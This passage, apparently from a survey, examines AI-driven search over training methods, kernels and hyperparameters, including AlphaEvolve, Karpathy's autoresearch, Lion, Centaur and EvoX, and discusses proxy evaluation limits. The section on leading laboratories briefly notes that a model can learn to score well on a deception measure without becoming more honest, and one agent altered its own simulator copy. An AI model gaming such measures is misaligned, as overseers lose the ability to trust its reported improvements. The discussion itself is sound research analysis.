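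The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Together, these figures show how small a part of training the kernel was. If it takes up a share $s$ of the time and then runs 1.23 times as fast, the saving is

$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19\,s ,$$

which equals 1% when $s$ is about 5%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have saved only about 5%. One per cent is still a lot of computing on a training run of that size, and the search took days, while engineers had needed months to tune such a kernel.

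AlphaEvolve also produced a faster component when it rewrote FlashAttention. The rewrite sped up the kernel by 32% and the surrounding code by 15%. But this version of the code ran a finished model for users, so the speedup made no difference to training.

### An agent that edits the training script

AlphaEvolve can also search for a better training method, as in the image-classifier example. There the language model proposes doubling the number of blocks so that the network can learn more complex features, and changing the update rule to shrink the parameters slightly so that the network does better on new images. Novikov and colleagues present this only as an illustration and give no score for the new network. Because the proposal makes both changes at once, a better score would not show which had helped.

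Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, does this with a much simpler loop. One file in the repository prepares the data and stays fixed during a search. Another, `train.py`, is the training script, and a third, `program.md`, holds Karpathy's instructions for the language model agent that edits the code. The agent edits `train.py`, trains for five minutes and compares the validation bits per byte with the best so far. If the new value is lower, the agent keeps the edited script as the new starting point. Otherwise it restores the old one.

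Autoresearch improves a single script, one change at a time, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. Autoresearch can therefore miss two changes that help only when combined. For example, if the agent tries a larger network and the score gets worse, it reverts the change, even if the larger network would have improved the score with a lower learning rate.

Garry's List, a blog, reproduces Karpathy's chart of one session, in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. Six of the eleven changes named there only adjusted settings on the 14-item list that Ferreira and colleagues extracted from the script. For example, the agent halved the batch size and raised one learning rate from 0.6 to 0.8. (The best classical tuners did at least as well as the agent on this script.) The other five adjusted values that were not on the list, such as a constant in the way the network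 encodes word positions, which the agent raised from 10,000 to 50,000, and the attention window in some layers, which it cut to an eighth of the text. These were all still values for things already in the script, so someone could have added them to a fixed space, but would first have had to guess that they mattered.

A rule that keeps every improvement will also keep some lucky ones. Suppose that none of the 83 changes had any effect and the scores differed only by chance. The $k$-th score would then be the best so far with probability $1/k$, so the agent would still keep about

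$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{83} \approx 4$$

of them. It kept 15, so it almost certainly found real improvements, but a few of the 15 probably do nothing. Every experiment also uses the same validation text. After another session, which lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually spoil that text as a test.

### Do the changes carry over?

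A change that helps a small network in a five-minute run is useful mainly if it also helps a larger one. Karpathy let the agent work for about two days on a 12-layer network from a project he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a 24-layer network. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

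This is good evidence that most of the gain was real, since 20 lucky changes would not have sped up a different network. But the changes were tested together, so some may have contributed nothing. The step from 12 layers to 24 is also small. A model that takes two hours to train is tiny by current standards, and the result is weak evidence about models that take months.

In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The time fell further, to 1.65 hours. The people who had worked out those ideas must deserve credit for at least some of this gain.

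The competition is also useful for measuring agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the goal as reaching a set validation loss in the shortest time on eight H100 graphics processors. Because many people have contributed over the years, the list of records shows roughly how much human effort each gain took. An agent's improvement to the record can then be compared with those human gains.

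Any test with a fixed time limit rewards faster components as well as better methods. If a technique makes the network learn 5% more from each step but makes each step take 10% longer, the network completes about 9% fewer steps in five minutes, so its score will probably get worse. The New Guard, another blog, ran 127 experiments with autoresearch on a laptop's graphics processor, which had a third of the memory that Karpathy's set-up assumes. Every sophisticated technique made the score worse, and only making the model faster helped. This is one person's experience on weak hardware, but one would expect it when the network has time for only a few steps.

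*What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) tested how much an agent gains by changing the architecture as well as the hyperparameters. The networks had about 8.6 million parameters and were trained on English text, protein sequences or SMILES, a notation that represents molecules as strings of characters. One agent could change anything in the training script, while another could change only hyperparameters. Each run consisted of about 100 five-minute experiments.

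On English, the average score was 1.153 bits per byte without a search, 1.147 with the settings-only agent and 1.123 with the unrestricted one. About 81% of the unrestricted agent's improvement therefore came from the architecture. On molecules, the settings-only agent's improvement was about one and a half times as large as the unrestricted agent's. The unrestricted agent seems to have used trials on redesigning the network that would have been more useful for tuning learning rates. With only three to five runs per agent, the exact percentages are uncertain.

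Wijaya also moved 41 of the agents' architectural changes between the three kinds of data, and all of them worked, with performance falling by less than 1%. But the total improvement was only 2.6% on English and less than 2% on molecules, so a drop of just under 1% could cancel much of it.

### What a five-minute test can miss

Seven hundred training runs take 58 hours on one processor if each lasts five minutes, and 58 days if each lasts two hours. A search over training methods therefore nearly always has to use proxy evaluation, and the gap between the proxy and a full training run is much wider for leading models. AlphaEvolve can spend 100 hours of computing on each candidate, which comes to half a million hours for 5,000 candidates. Even so, 100 hours on one chip is far too little to train a leading model once.

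Wijaya trained 20 randomly chosen architectures on molecules for five minutes and for two hours to measure how well the short run predicts the long one. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the short run puts about 69% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing the best of the 20 after five minutes would then capture, on average, a little over half of the advantage of choosing the best after two hours.

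The estimate is rough, since with only 20 architectures, a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.8 would be compatible with the result. It may also be too high for a real search. Randomly chosen architectures differ a lot, while the candidates late in a search are mostly small variations on one good design, and Wijaya notes that the short test can misorder designs that perform similarly.

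Some of the disagreement is random, and repeating the short runs would reduce it. The rest comes from a consistent bias toward whatever learns quickly, which repetition would not remove. A small network completes more steps in five minutes than a large one and may lead then, even if the large one would overtake it within the hour. Learning rates have the same problem, since longer training calls for lower ones. When Karpathy's agent halved the batch size, the reason noted on the chart was "more steps". Taking more steps clearly helps in a five-minute run but may not in a run of several weeks.

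### Lion, an update rule found on small tasks

Lion is the best-known training method to come out of program search, and its history shows what small tests can and can't find. Xiangning Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, described it in 2023 in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They searched over short programs that each compute one step of training. As in AutoML-Zero, the proposer made random edits, but the search started from AdamW, the most widely used update rule.

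Each candidate trained small models on small amounts of data. To avoid choosing a program that worked only on those tasks, the researchers tested the promising ones on larger and larger tasks and kept one that still did well. They also simplified the winning program by hand, since evolution had left in lines that made little difference. The result is short:

$$c = \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)\, g .$$

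Here $g$ is the slope of the loss, $m$ is a running average of earlier slopes, $w$ is the parameters, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at each step. The usual values are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$.

Lion uses only the sign of $c$, so a parameter with an average slope of 0.3 and one with 0.0003 both move by $\eta$, apart from the weight decay. AdamW divides each step by an estimate of how large that parameter's slopes usually are, so it stores two numbers for each parameter. Lion stores one, which halves the memory needed for these numbers.

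Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points and reduced the computing needed for image generation by a factor of up to 2.3. These models were far larger than the ones used in the search, so the discovery carried over to larger models. On language models, Lion was about as good as AdamW or somewhat better.

Later comparisons on language models have been less favourable to Lion. Rosie Zhao and colleagues at Harvard found in 2024 that Lion, Adam and a third rule performed about equally well once each had been tuned, and that only plain gradient descent was clearly worse. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared Lion and other rules with a carefully tuned AdamW on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while 0.1 is usual for AdamW. A rule found by program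 search therefore still needs ordinary hyperparameter optimisation, because reusing another rule's settings will give a misleading result.

The rules that beat AdamW in Wen and colleagues' tests treat each weight matrix as a whole, like Muon, which people designed. Karpathy's script uses Muon for the main matrices and AdamW for the rest. The rules that beat AdamW trained models about 1.4 times as fast as it did at 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Small tests can therefore be a poor guide to results at larger sizes, whether a person or an automated search designed the rule.

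### Searching for the evaluator as well

Someone has to decide how small a proxy can be before its rankings become useless. DuoDiscover, introduced by Shubham Agarwal and colleagues in *DuoDiscover: Scaling Autonomous Discovery Beyond the Evaluation Bottleneck* (October 2026), gives part of this job to the agents, which work on the design and on quick tests for it at the same time. The system uses a slower shared test to select which designs to keep.

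The most detailed figures on this approach come from chip design, where evaluation is also very slow. In November, Kon, Jain and colleagues adapted DuoDiscover to prefetcher design in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026). A prefetcher is the part of a processor that guesses which data a program will need next and loads it in advance. Fully evaluating one design requires simulating the processor on hundreds of recorded programs, which takes more than a day.

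The search therefore had three levels. Agents screened about 19,800 designs with their own quick tests, which took between a second and 34 minutes. They submitted 1,521 of these to a shared test that took two to four hours, and 22 designs went through the full 25-hour evaluation. Running the full evaluation on all 19,800, one after another, would have taken more than 50 years.

For each submitted design, the system also recorded whether the agent's quick test agreed with the shared test about which of two designs was better:

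| Recorded programs in the quick test | Speed relative to the shared test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times as fast | 86% |
| 16–20 | 26 times | 77% |
| 7–15 | 65 times | 57% |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% |

The smallest tests did no better than chance. They were also not the fastest, because every test takes some time to build and start. The 86% is based on only 22 pairs, but the decline is clear. For comparison, Wijaya's five-minute runs were 24 times as fast as the two-hour runs and ordered about 69% of pairs correctly.

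How a test is shortened also affects how well it ranks designs. Kon and colleagues tried two ways of shortening a test on eight published prefetchers whose correct ranking they knew. Running all the recorded programs for less time kept 26 of the 28 pairs in the correct order. Using fewer programs kept only 21 in order and put a different design first. A similar experiment with language models would compare shorter runs on varied data with longer runs on a narrow sample.

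The agents chose their tests poorly. About 80% of the recorded pairs came from the two smallest kinds of test, and the system had to reset every agent to the 56-program version at regular intervals. A poor quick test can keep a good design from reaching the shared test, and that loss goes undetected. Kon and colleagues argue that a poor quick test cannot hurt the search, since only the shared test decides which designs survive, but this holds only for bad designs that look good on the quick test.

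Some of the agents' tests were experiments rather than attempts to rank designs. One agent changed its private copy of the simulator so that looking up memory addresses took no time. Some programs ran up to 19% faster, which showed how much those lookups were slowing the processor. The agent then built a mechanism that keeps the relevant data nearby, which gained 1.24% on the shared test. The changes to the simulator could not inflate a score, because the system evaluated every submission with a clean copy.

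The final design made the processor 9.2% faster than the standard one, compared with 3.5% for the best human entry in a 2026 competition. It also did well on recorded programs that the search had not used. Each such search took between 50,000 and 133,000 processor-core hours for the shared tests alone, so few organisations can afford one, even with good proxies.

### Use at the leading laboratories

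The Gemini kernel shows that a leading laboratory has used program search since at least 2025. It is harder to say how much such searches now contribute to the models themselves. The most direct evidence is Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). According to Decrypt's article that month, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

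Most production code is written without evaluator-driven search. When an engineer asks a model for a function and then reviews it, no score is used to choose among thousands of versions. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how well program search works where a good evaluator exists.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that agents already control part of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models.

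The two statements can both be true. AI may be doing a growing share of the work while each further gain takes more work than the last, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. The laboratory also released new models between October and the end of November. But the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend, while the interview remark included no figure that anyone could check. "Recursive self-improvement" is a much wider term than program search. It could cover a faster kernel, an agent that edits training scripts, or a model that writes training data, and only some of that involves selecting among candidates by an automatic score.

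Anthropic's August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, is closer to the searches in this section. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evaluator-driven search over training methods, because the agents could use a measure of each failure to check whether a method had worked. It also carries the risks of proxy evaluation. A method that makes a small model less sycophantic may not do the same for a large one, and a model can learn to do well on a measure of deception without becoming more honest.

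In a separate project, Anthropic runs teams of Claude agents in parallel, each in its own isolated workspace. The agents propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings and code, much as AlphaEvolve includes earlier programs in its prompts. Anthropic wants to give the agents well-specified problems so that its researchers have more time for the vaguer ones that most need human judgment.

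## Fixed spaces and code editing compared under equal budgets

A classical optimiser can tune the listed settings of Karpathy's training script, and a language model can edit the script's code, so the two approaches can be compared directly. Ferreira and colleagues ran nine methods on the script. Each got 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and ran with three random seeds, starting from Karpathy's settings.

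Four of the nine methods are classical: TPE, CMA-ES, SMAC and random search. Another four rely on a language model. One is the code-editing agent, which rewrites the whole script, and another is an agent with the same goal that can only choose values for the 14 listed settings. The other two are versions of LLAMBO, which follows the steps of Bayesian optimisation but has a language model predict the scores. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model.

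The main tests used the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open language model. Ferreira and colleagues repeated the code editing and Centaur tests with other models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the best validation bits per byte, averaged over the seeds, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Can change | Best score | Runs out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
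| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen 27B | any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
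| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to settings, Qwen 27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The agent limited to settings barely improved on the starting score of about 0.991. Its settings changed little between trials, by an average distance of 0.06, compared with 0.41 for TPE. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, found the same pattern on mathematical problems for which the language models had no prior knowledge. After ten random trials, the models always proposed a next point close to the best one so far. With 50 trials per problem, this worked well on functions with many good low points, where the models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 problems on average. They won only 40 of 100 on simulated physical systems, where good solutions were isolated, and 13 of 48 on standard test functions with five settings.

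Memory failures explain only part of the ranking. LLAMBO's language model was given the record of earlier crashes, yet its trials ran out of memory about as often as those of random search. But SMAC was among the better methods even though 36% of its trials failed, and the agent that could only change settings came last with almost no failures. A search can avoid crashes by staying close to its starting point, but it then finds little improvement.

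### How firm the classical lead is

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat pure language-model agents, even with the strongest models they tried. This is well supported for agents limited to the 14 settings. For code editing with Opus 4.6, the difference from TPE is 0.0002, and the standard error of that difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019 ,$$

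nearly ten times as large. The Opus agent also scored slightly better than SMAC and CMA-ES, by margins that are just as inconclusive. The experiment shows a tie between the best classical methods and the best code-editing agent.

Counting the time the language models spent writing proposals would favour TPE. The Opus agent wrote about 300 complete scripts. If each took a minute, the search would last 29 hours instead of 24, and model fees would be an additional cost.

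The fixed list also favours the classical methods, because Karpathy had already written the script's main settings as named constants with sensible values. With a less tidy script, someone would have to find the important settings before TPE could start, whereas an agent that edits code can work without such a list.

As in Karpathy's session, much of what other code-editing agents find on this script is on the list. *AutoScientists*, a system in which teams of agents edit the script, lowered the score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. The first change the agents kept, halving the batch size, accounted for 0.0090 of the 0.0171 improvement (*AutoScientists*, 2026). Other changes were off the list, such as running one of Muon's internal calculations four times per step instead of five.

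The agent's results also depend on the language model and on the loop around it. Code editing reached only 0.9910 with a Qwen model of 0.8 billion parameters, so nearly all of its improvement required a more capable model. Edits by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, failed in 87% to 94% of trials, mostly because the script crashed. In *GEAR* (2026), Karpathy's loop stopped improving after the 50th of 100 trials and ended at 0.9823. Three versions that kept several scripts all beat it, though each was run only once.

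Changing the unit of the budget could also change the ranking. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark that includes TPE alongside agents using the newer Claude Opus 5, gives each search 100 experiments, including any that crash. Under that rule, a memory failure would use up one of the 100 experiments instead of a few seconds, which would hurt random search and SMAC far more than the Opus agent.

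### How Centaur combines the two

Centaur runs CMA-ES over the 14 settings. On about 30% of the trials, chosen at random, a language model can replace the candidate that CMA-ES proposes. The model receives that candidate, the current mean, step size and covariance matrix of CMA-ES, the five best candidates and the last 20 trials. Qwen 27B replaced the proposal every time. CMA-ES updates its search using the result of whichever candidate ran.

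Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because these numbers are easy to describe in a prompt. TPE's two densities would be much harder to describe.

In one trial, CMA-ES had proposed a network in which every layer draws on the whole text, with batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model switched every layer to nearby text only, which saves memory, and rounded the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised one learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised network achieved the best score of that run up to that point. CMA-ES could have learned to favour such settings only by trial and error.

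With Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average of all the methods in the main comparison. Its lead over TPE is 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs each. The Qwen 27B version's lead over TPE is well within the noise, though its results varied much less between seeds than those of CMA-ES alone.

The language model's knowledge may not explain the improvement. In the run with this example, the model made 32% of the proposals but only 25% of those that set a new best score, so its proposals were no more successful than those of CMA-ES. The tiny Qwen model, making 10% of the proposals, reached 0.9744, almost the same as Opus with 30%. Perhaps CMA-ES benefits from any occasional push away from its current path. Replacing the language model with random pushes would test this, but none of the nine methods does so.

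Too many proposals from the language model ruin the search:

| Share of proposals from the language model | Qwen 0.8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

At 80%, Centaur with the larger model did far worse than CMA-ES alone and about as badly as the same model choosing settings by itself. This is probably because CMA-ES then learns mostly from the model's cautious proposals and gets little information about the rest of the space. Except for the 30% row, these figures come from two seeds. Ferreira and colleagues did not repeat the test with Opus, so a larger share might still work with a stronger model.

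In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) reran Centaur with Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 other problems, including test functions, simulated chemical reactions and neural network tuning, with ten seeds each. Centaur did worse than Ax, a standard package for Bayesian optimisation, on all 11. Brunzema and colleagues were promoting their own system, but the gaps are large. The researchers suggest that Centaur loses time because the language model can contribute only after CMA-ES has warmed up, and then only at a fixed rate.

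In their own system, Sara, the language model decides when to consult a Gaussian process. It can request predictions, narrow the ranges, and get a candidate that it then accepts or replaces. Without a description of the problem, Sara did about as well as Ax. With one, it started from better candidates and usually ended with better ones. On Dionis, one of the network-tuning problems, the median gap to the best possible result was 2.6 for Sara, 3.0 for Ax and 15.6 for Centaur. Sara therefore adds to the evidence for hybrids from Centaur, but how well a hybrid performs depends on how its two parts share the work.

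### Separating architecture from tuning

TPE and the code-editing agent differ in both their search space and their proposer, so Ferreira and colleagues' experiment can't show which of the two matters. Wijaya's comparison of an unrestricted agent with a settings-only agent avoids this problem because GPT-5.4 drove both. A third condition drew random architectures and left the other settings unchanged, and a fourth used the unmodified script. Wijaya's experiment took 3,106 five-minute training runs, or about 259 hours.

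If $b$ is the average of the best scores in a condition, the improvement splits into two parts:

$$b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(b_{\text{default}} - b_{\text{tuning}})}_{\text{tuning}} + \underbrace{(b_{\text{tuning}} - b_{\text{full}})}_{\text{architecture}} .$$

| Data | Total improvement (bits per byte) | Tuning | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 0.0299 | 19% | 81% |
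| Protein sequences | 0.0098 | 6% | 94% |
| Molecules | 0.0102 | 151% | −51% |

The tuning share for molecules exceeds 100% because the settings-only agent did better there, scoring 0.581 against 0.586 (lower is better). The protein figures mean little because neither part was statistically significant.

The result for molecules is also weaker than it appears in Wijaya's abstract, which gives a p-value of 0.001 for tuning beating the full search. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.) In the detailed results, that p-value is for tuning compared with the unmodified script. The p-value for the final scores of tuning and the full search is 0.246, so the difference could easily be luck. The evidence that tuning improved the score sooner is better, with a p-value of 0.015 for a measure that covers the whole run.

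Ferreira and colleagues draw the line between settings and architecture in a different place from Wijaya, so the result for English contradicts theirs less than it seems to. If architecture brings 81% of the improvement, a search over settings should fall far behind an agent that can redesign the network. But Ferreira and colleagues' 14 settings include the network's depth, its width, the size of its attention heads and the pattern of attention, while Wijaya's tuning agent was not allowed to change any part of the network's structure. TPE could therefore change some of what Wijaya counts as architecture.

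The 81% may also be too high because a language model did the tuning. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 27B gained almost nothing from tuning the 14 settings, while TPE gained 0.014. GPT-5.4 is a stronger model and tuned well on molecules, but a classical optimiser, which Wijaya did not test, might still have gained more on English.

The random architectures came from a small fixed space with choices of depth, width, number of attention heads, attention type and one operation inside each layer. On English, the unrestricted agent was not significantly better than this random search over the whole run. With only three to five runs per condition, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but the result suggests that the small space contained part of the architecture gain. Other useful changes were outside all these lists of choices. In the best English networks, for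 example, all the attention heads in a layer shared one set of stored values, which saves memory and computation.

### Searches with very few trials

A language model's knowledge should matter more when a search gets only a handful of trials than when it gets about 300, as on Karpathy's script. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 machine-learning projects, with five trials after a shared first run. A score of 0 means no improvement on the first run, and 1 means matching the project's published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, compared with −0.03 for random search and −0.11 for TPE.

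Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which counts the last trial instead of the best one. Random search's last candidate is no more likely to be good than any other, and a real user would keep the best. If the best trial counted, including the first run, no method could score below zero. Five trials are also very few for TPE, because the version in Optuna draws its first ten candidates at random by default. The benchmark does show that the better agents can make good use of a few results and logs, and that smaller language models do much worse.

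An early lead may also come simply from the starting configuration. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems of this kind begin with a fixed default before the language model proposes anything. They compared such a system with classical methods on eight tabular datasets, with five seeds each.

| Average validation accuracy after | 1 trial | 5 trials | 12 trials | 40 trials |
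|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, starting from the default | 88.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% | not run on all datasets |
| TPE | 86.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Random search | 83.7% | 88.2% | 89.2% | 90.0% |

The 88.7% is the default's score. The language model's proposals added 0.4 points in validation and nothing on held-out data. When random search started from the same default, the language model led by 0.2 points after two trials and trailed by 0.37 after 12. People who tune small models on tabular data can therefore get the same early advantage from a sensible default. This finding doesn't carry over directly to Huai and colleagues' benchmark, where every method began with the same first run.

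Classical search didn't gain much on held-out data either. On seven of the eight datasets, all the full searches ended about level with the default. On the eighth, where the task is to classify vehicles from their outlines, TPE reached 81.4% while the language model stayed near the default's 73.5%. The language model showed the cautious behaviour that Redko and colleagues observed, which is harmful when the best settings are far from the usual ones.

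### Letting the language model design the space

The results so far suggest letting the language model make the choices that depend on knowledge and leaving the numerical ones to a classical method. Jeong and colleagues divide the work this way in AgentNAS, where a language model designs both a network and the fixed space of slots around it. The model first tests up to 160 networks and training recipes in shortened runs. Some slots hold a whole stage of the network, and the model writes several alternatives for each. Others sit between the stages and do nothing at first, so the search can add a small operation there. The search can also rescale the learning rate, because a changed network may need a different one.

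Twenty slots with eight options each give $8^{20}$ combinations, or about $10^{18}$, roughly as many as the DARTS space has. Regularised evolution tries up to 160 of them.

AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 tasks. The second search brought its largest gain on Spherical, a task that uses images projected onto a sphere, where error fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. The best published method in the comparison had 48.23% error. The AgentNAS results are from single runs, and the figures for the other methods come from their original papers, which used different training recipes and budgets.

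Jeong and colleagues later repeated six of the tasks with ten seeds. The second search reduced the average error on Spherical only from 47.42% to 45.21%, while the gain in the first run had been nearly three times as large. The second search brought a significant improvement on three of the six tasks, but the average test error rose slightly on the other three.

The training recipe also explains part of AgentNAS's lead over other methods. On Spherical, einspace had an error of 66.37%. When Jeong and colleagues retrained their network with the einspace recipe, its error rose from 38.71% to 58.83%, which cut its lead from about 28 points to less than 8. But tuning only the recipe of the language model's first network lowered the error from 77.32% to just 68.41%, while changing the network as well lowered it to 45.08%.

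Jeong and colleagues compared the two kinds of search under equal budgets. After the language model's first 160 trials, they either let it continue or switched to evolution over a space of options written by the model. Switching gave better results for several combinations of task and language model, but it requires a model that can build a usable space. When the smaller Qwen3.6 wrote the options, some were faulty, and the evolutionary search made the result worse on five of six tasks.

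Gallego (2026), in *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization*, explains why such a division can help. A language model that proposes a new structure also has to guess the numbers in it, and a good structure with badly guessed numbers looks like a bad one. Let $f(s, \theta)$ be the score of structure $s$ with numbers $\theta$, and let $\bar\theta$ be the model's guess. The guess costs the structure

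$$\Delta(s) = \max_\theta f(s, \theta) - f(s, \bar\theta) .$$

An ordinary program search will choose a worse structure over a better one if the difference in $\Delta$ is larger than the difference in their best possible scores. In Gallego's method, the model writes the structure with a blank for each number and gives a range for it. CMA-ES then fills in the blanks before the search evaluates the structure.

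In one test, a language model wrote rules for a team of simulated players who must both gather apples and keep a river clean. With the model's guessed numbers, one rule scored −0.10, the worst result, but after tuning it scored 0.58 and tied for the best. The ordinary search, which did no tuning, discarded that rule and ended at 0.48. The hybrid had a larger budget, however. Both methods got the same number of proposals from the language model, but the hybrid also got about 100 evaluations to tune each one. The extra evaluations hardly matter when each takes seconds. On Karpathy's script, 100 evaluations take more than eight hours, so a 24-hour search could test only two structures. For such cases, Gallego recommends a method that needs fewer trials.

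*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process on that same script. The language model lists features of the script that could vary and proposes candidates, and the Gaussian process selects the one with the highest expected improvement for training. When progress stalls, the language model adds new dimensions or reshapes the old ones. The search continues to use the earlier trials, so it doesn't have to start again for each new structure.

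In their example run, this hybrid lowered the score from 1.0069 to 0.9342, while Karpathy's original loop stopped improving at 0.9767 after about 255 trials. Yu and colleagues describe the hybrid's reduction as 2.4 times the loop's. They also report a longer search by a language model alone, which reached about 0.956 after 875 trials. If that search started from the same score, the hybrid's reduction was only 1.4 times as large as that search's.

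The biggest single improvement, 0.0275, came from adding a table that memorises short sequences of text using almost no computation. This is about twice TPE's total gain in Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, and no choice of the 14 settings could have produced it. The rest of the breakdown is harder to interpret because it includes features that Karpathy's script already had, such as the Muon update rule, among the hybrid's improvements.

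Yu and colleagues also switched off parts of the system. When the model could no longer add dimensions, the search levelled off at a worse score. The search also did worse when it picked the candidate with the best predicted score and ignored the uncertainty. Adding dimensions and accounting for uncertainty therefore both seem to help, although Yu and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs on this script.

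## How much of the gain comes from the search itself

A code-evolution run can do well because its loop of selecting, editing and testing programs is good, because the language model already contains a lot of knowledge, or because people chose a suitable evaluator, starting program and prompt. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Some think evolution, context and strong models all matter, so better loops will bring better results. Others think most of the gain comes from the formulation of the problem and the language model's knowledge, and that a very simple loop would do almost as well.

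### Evidence that the loop matters

The AlphaEvolve paper reports that removing evolution made results significantly worse on both tasks tested, faster matrix multiplication and the kissing problem. Without evolution, the language model received the same initial program every time and never saw an improved one. Leaving background information out of the prompt also made results significantly worse on both tasks. On the matrix task, the same happened when the system used only a small language model, when it could change only the loss function instead of the whole file, and when the instructions in the prompt stayed fixed.

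The developers ran each version three times and averaged over several targets, so luck is a less likely explanation, but two tasks are a small sample. The prompt test also supports the view that the gain doesn't come only from the search, because people supply the background information.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, let a system rewrite its own search strategy, the rule that decides which earlier programs go into the prompt and what kind of change to request. EvoX starts by picking programs at random. After every 10 of its 100 steps, it checks how much the best score has risen. If progress has stalled, a language model writes a new strategy, using a record of how earlier ones performed. The record rates each strategy by

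$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}},$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best scores at the start and end of a window of $W$ steps. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to make.

On a task of filtering a noisy signal, random picking stalled at a score of 0.530. EvoX first tried refining only the best program, which didn't help. It then combined programs that were good at different things, such as smoothness and fast response, which raised its score by 0.119. Its final score was 34% higher than random picking's.

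Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA on 196 tasks, 172 of them from one collection of programming problems. On that collection, EvoX's median score was 75.5 out of 100, and the next best system's was 56.2. With GPT-5, EvoX found the best or equal-best solution on 7 of 8 mathematical tasks.

These results show which system is ahead after 100 steps, and the gaps depend on the language model. One task is to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best of three ShinkaEvolve runs reached 2.5161 with GPT-5 but 2.6358 with Gemini 3.0 Pro, while EvoX reached 2.6359 with both. The results table for computer-systems tasks also contains errors, because in two places it lists an average of three runs that is better than the best run.

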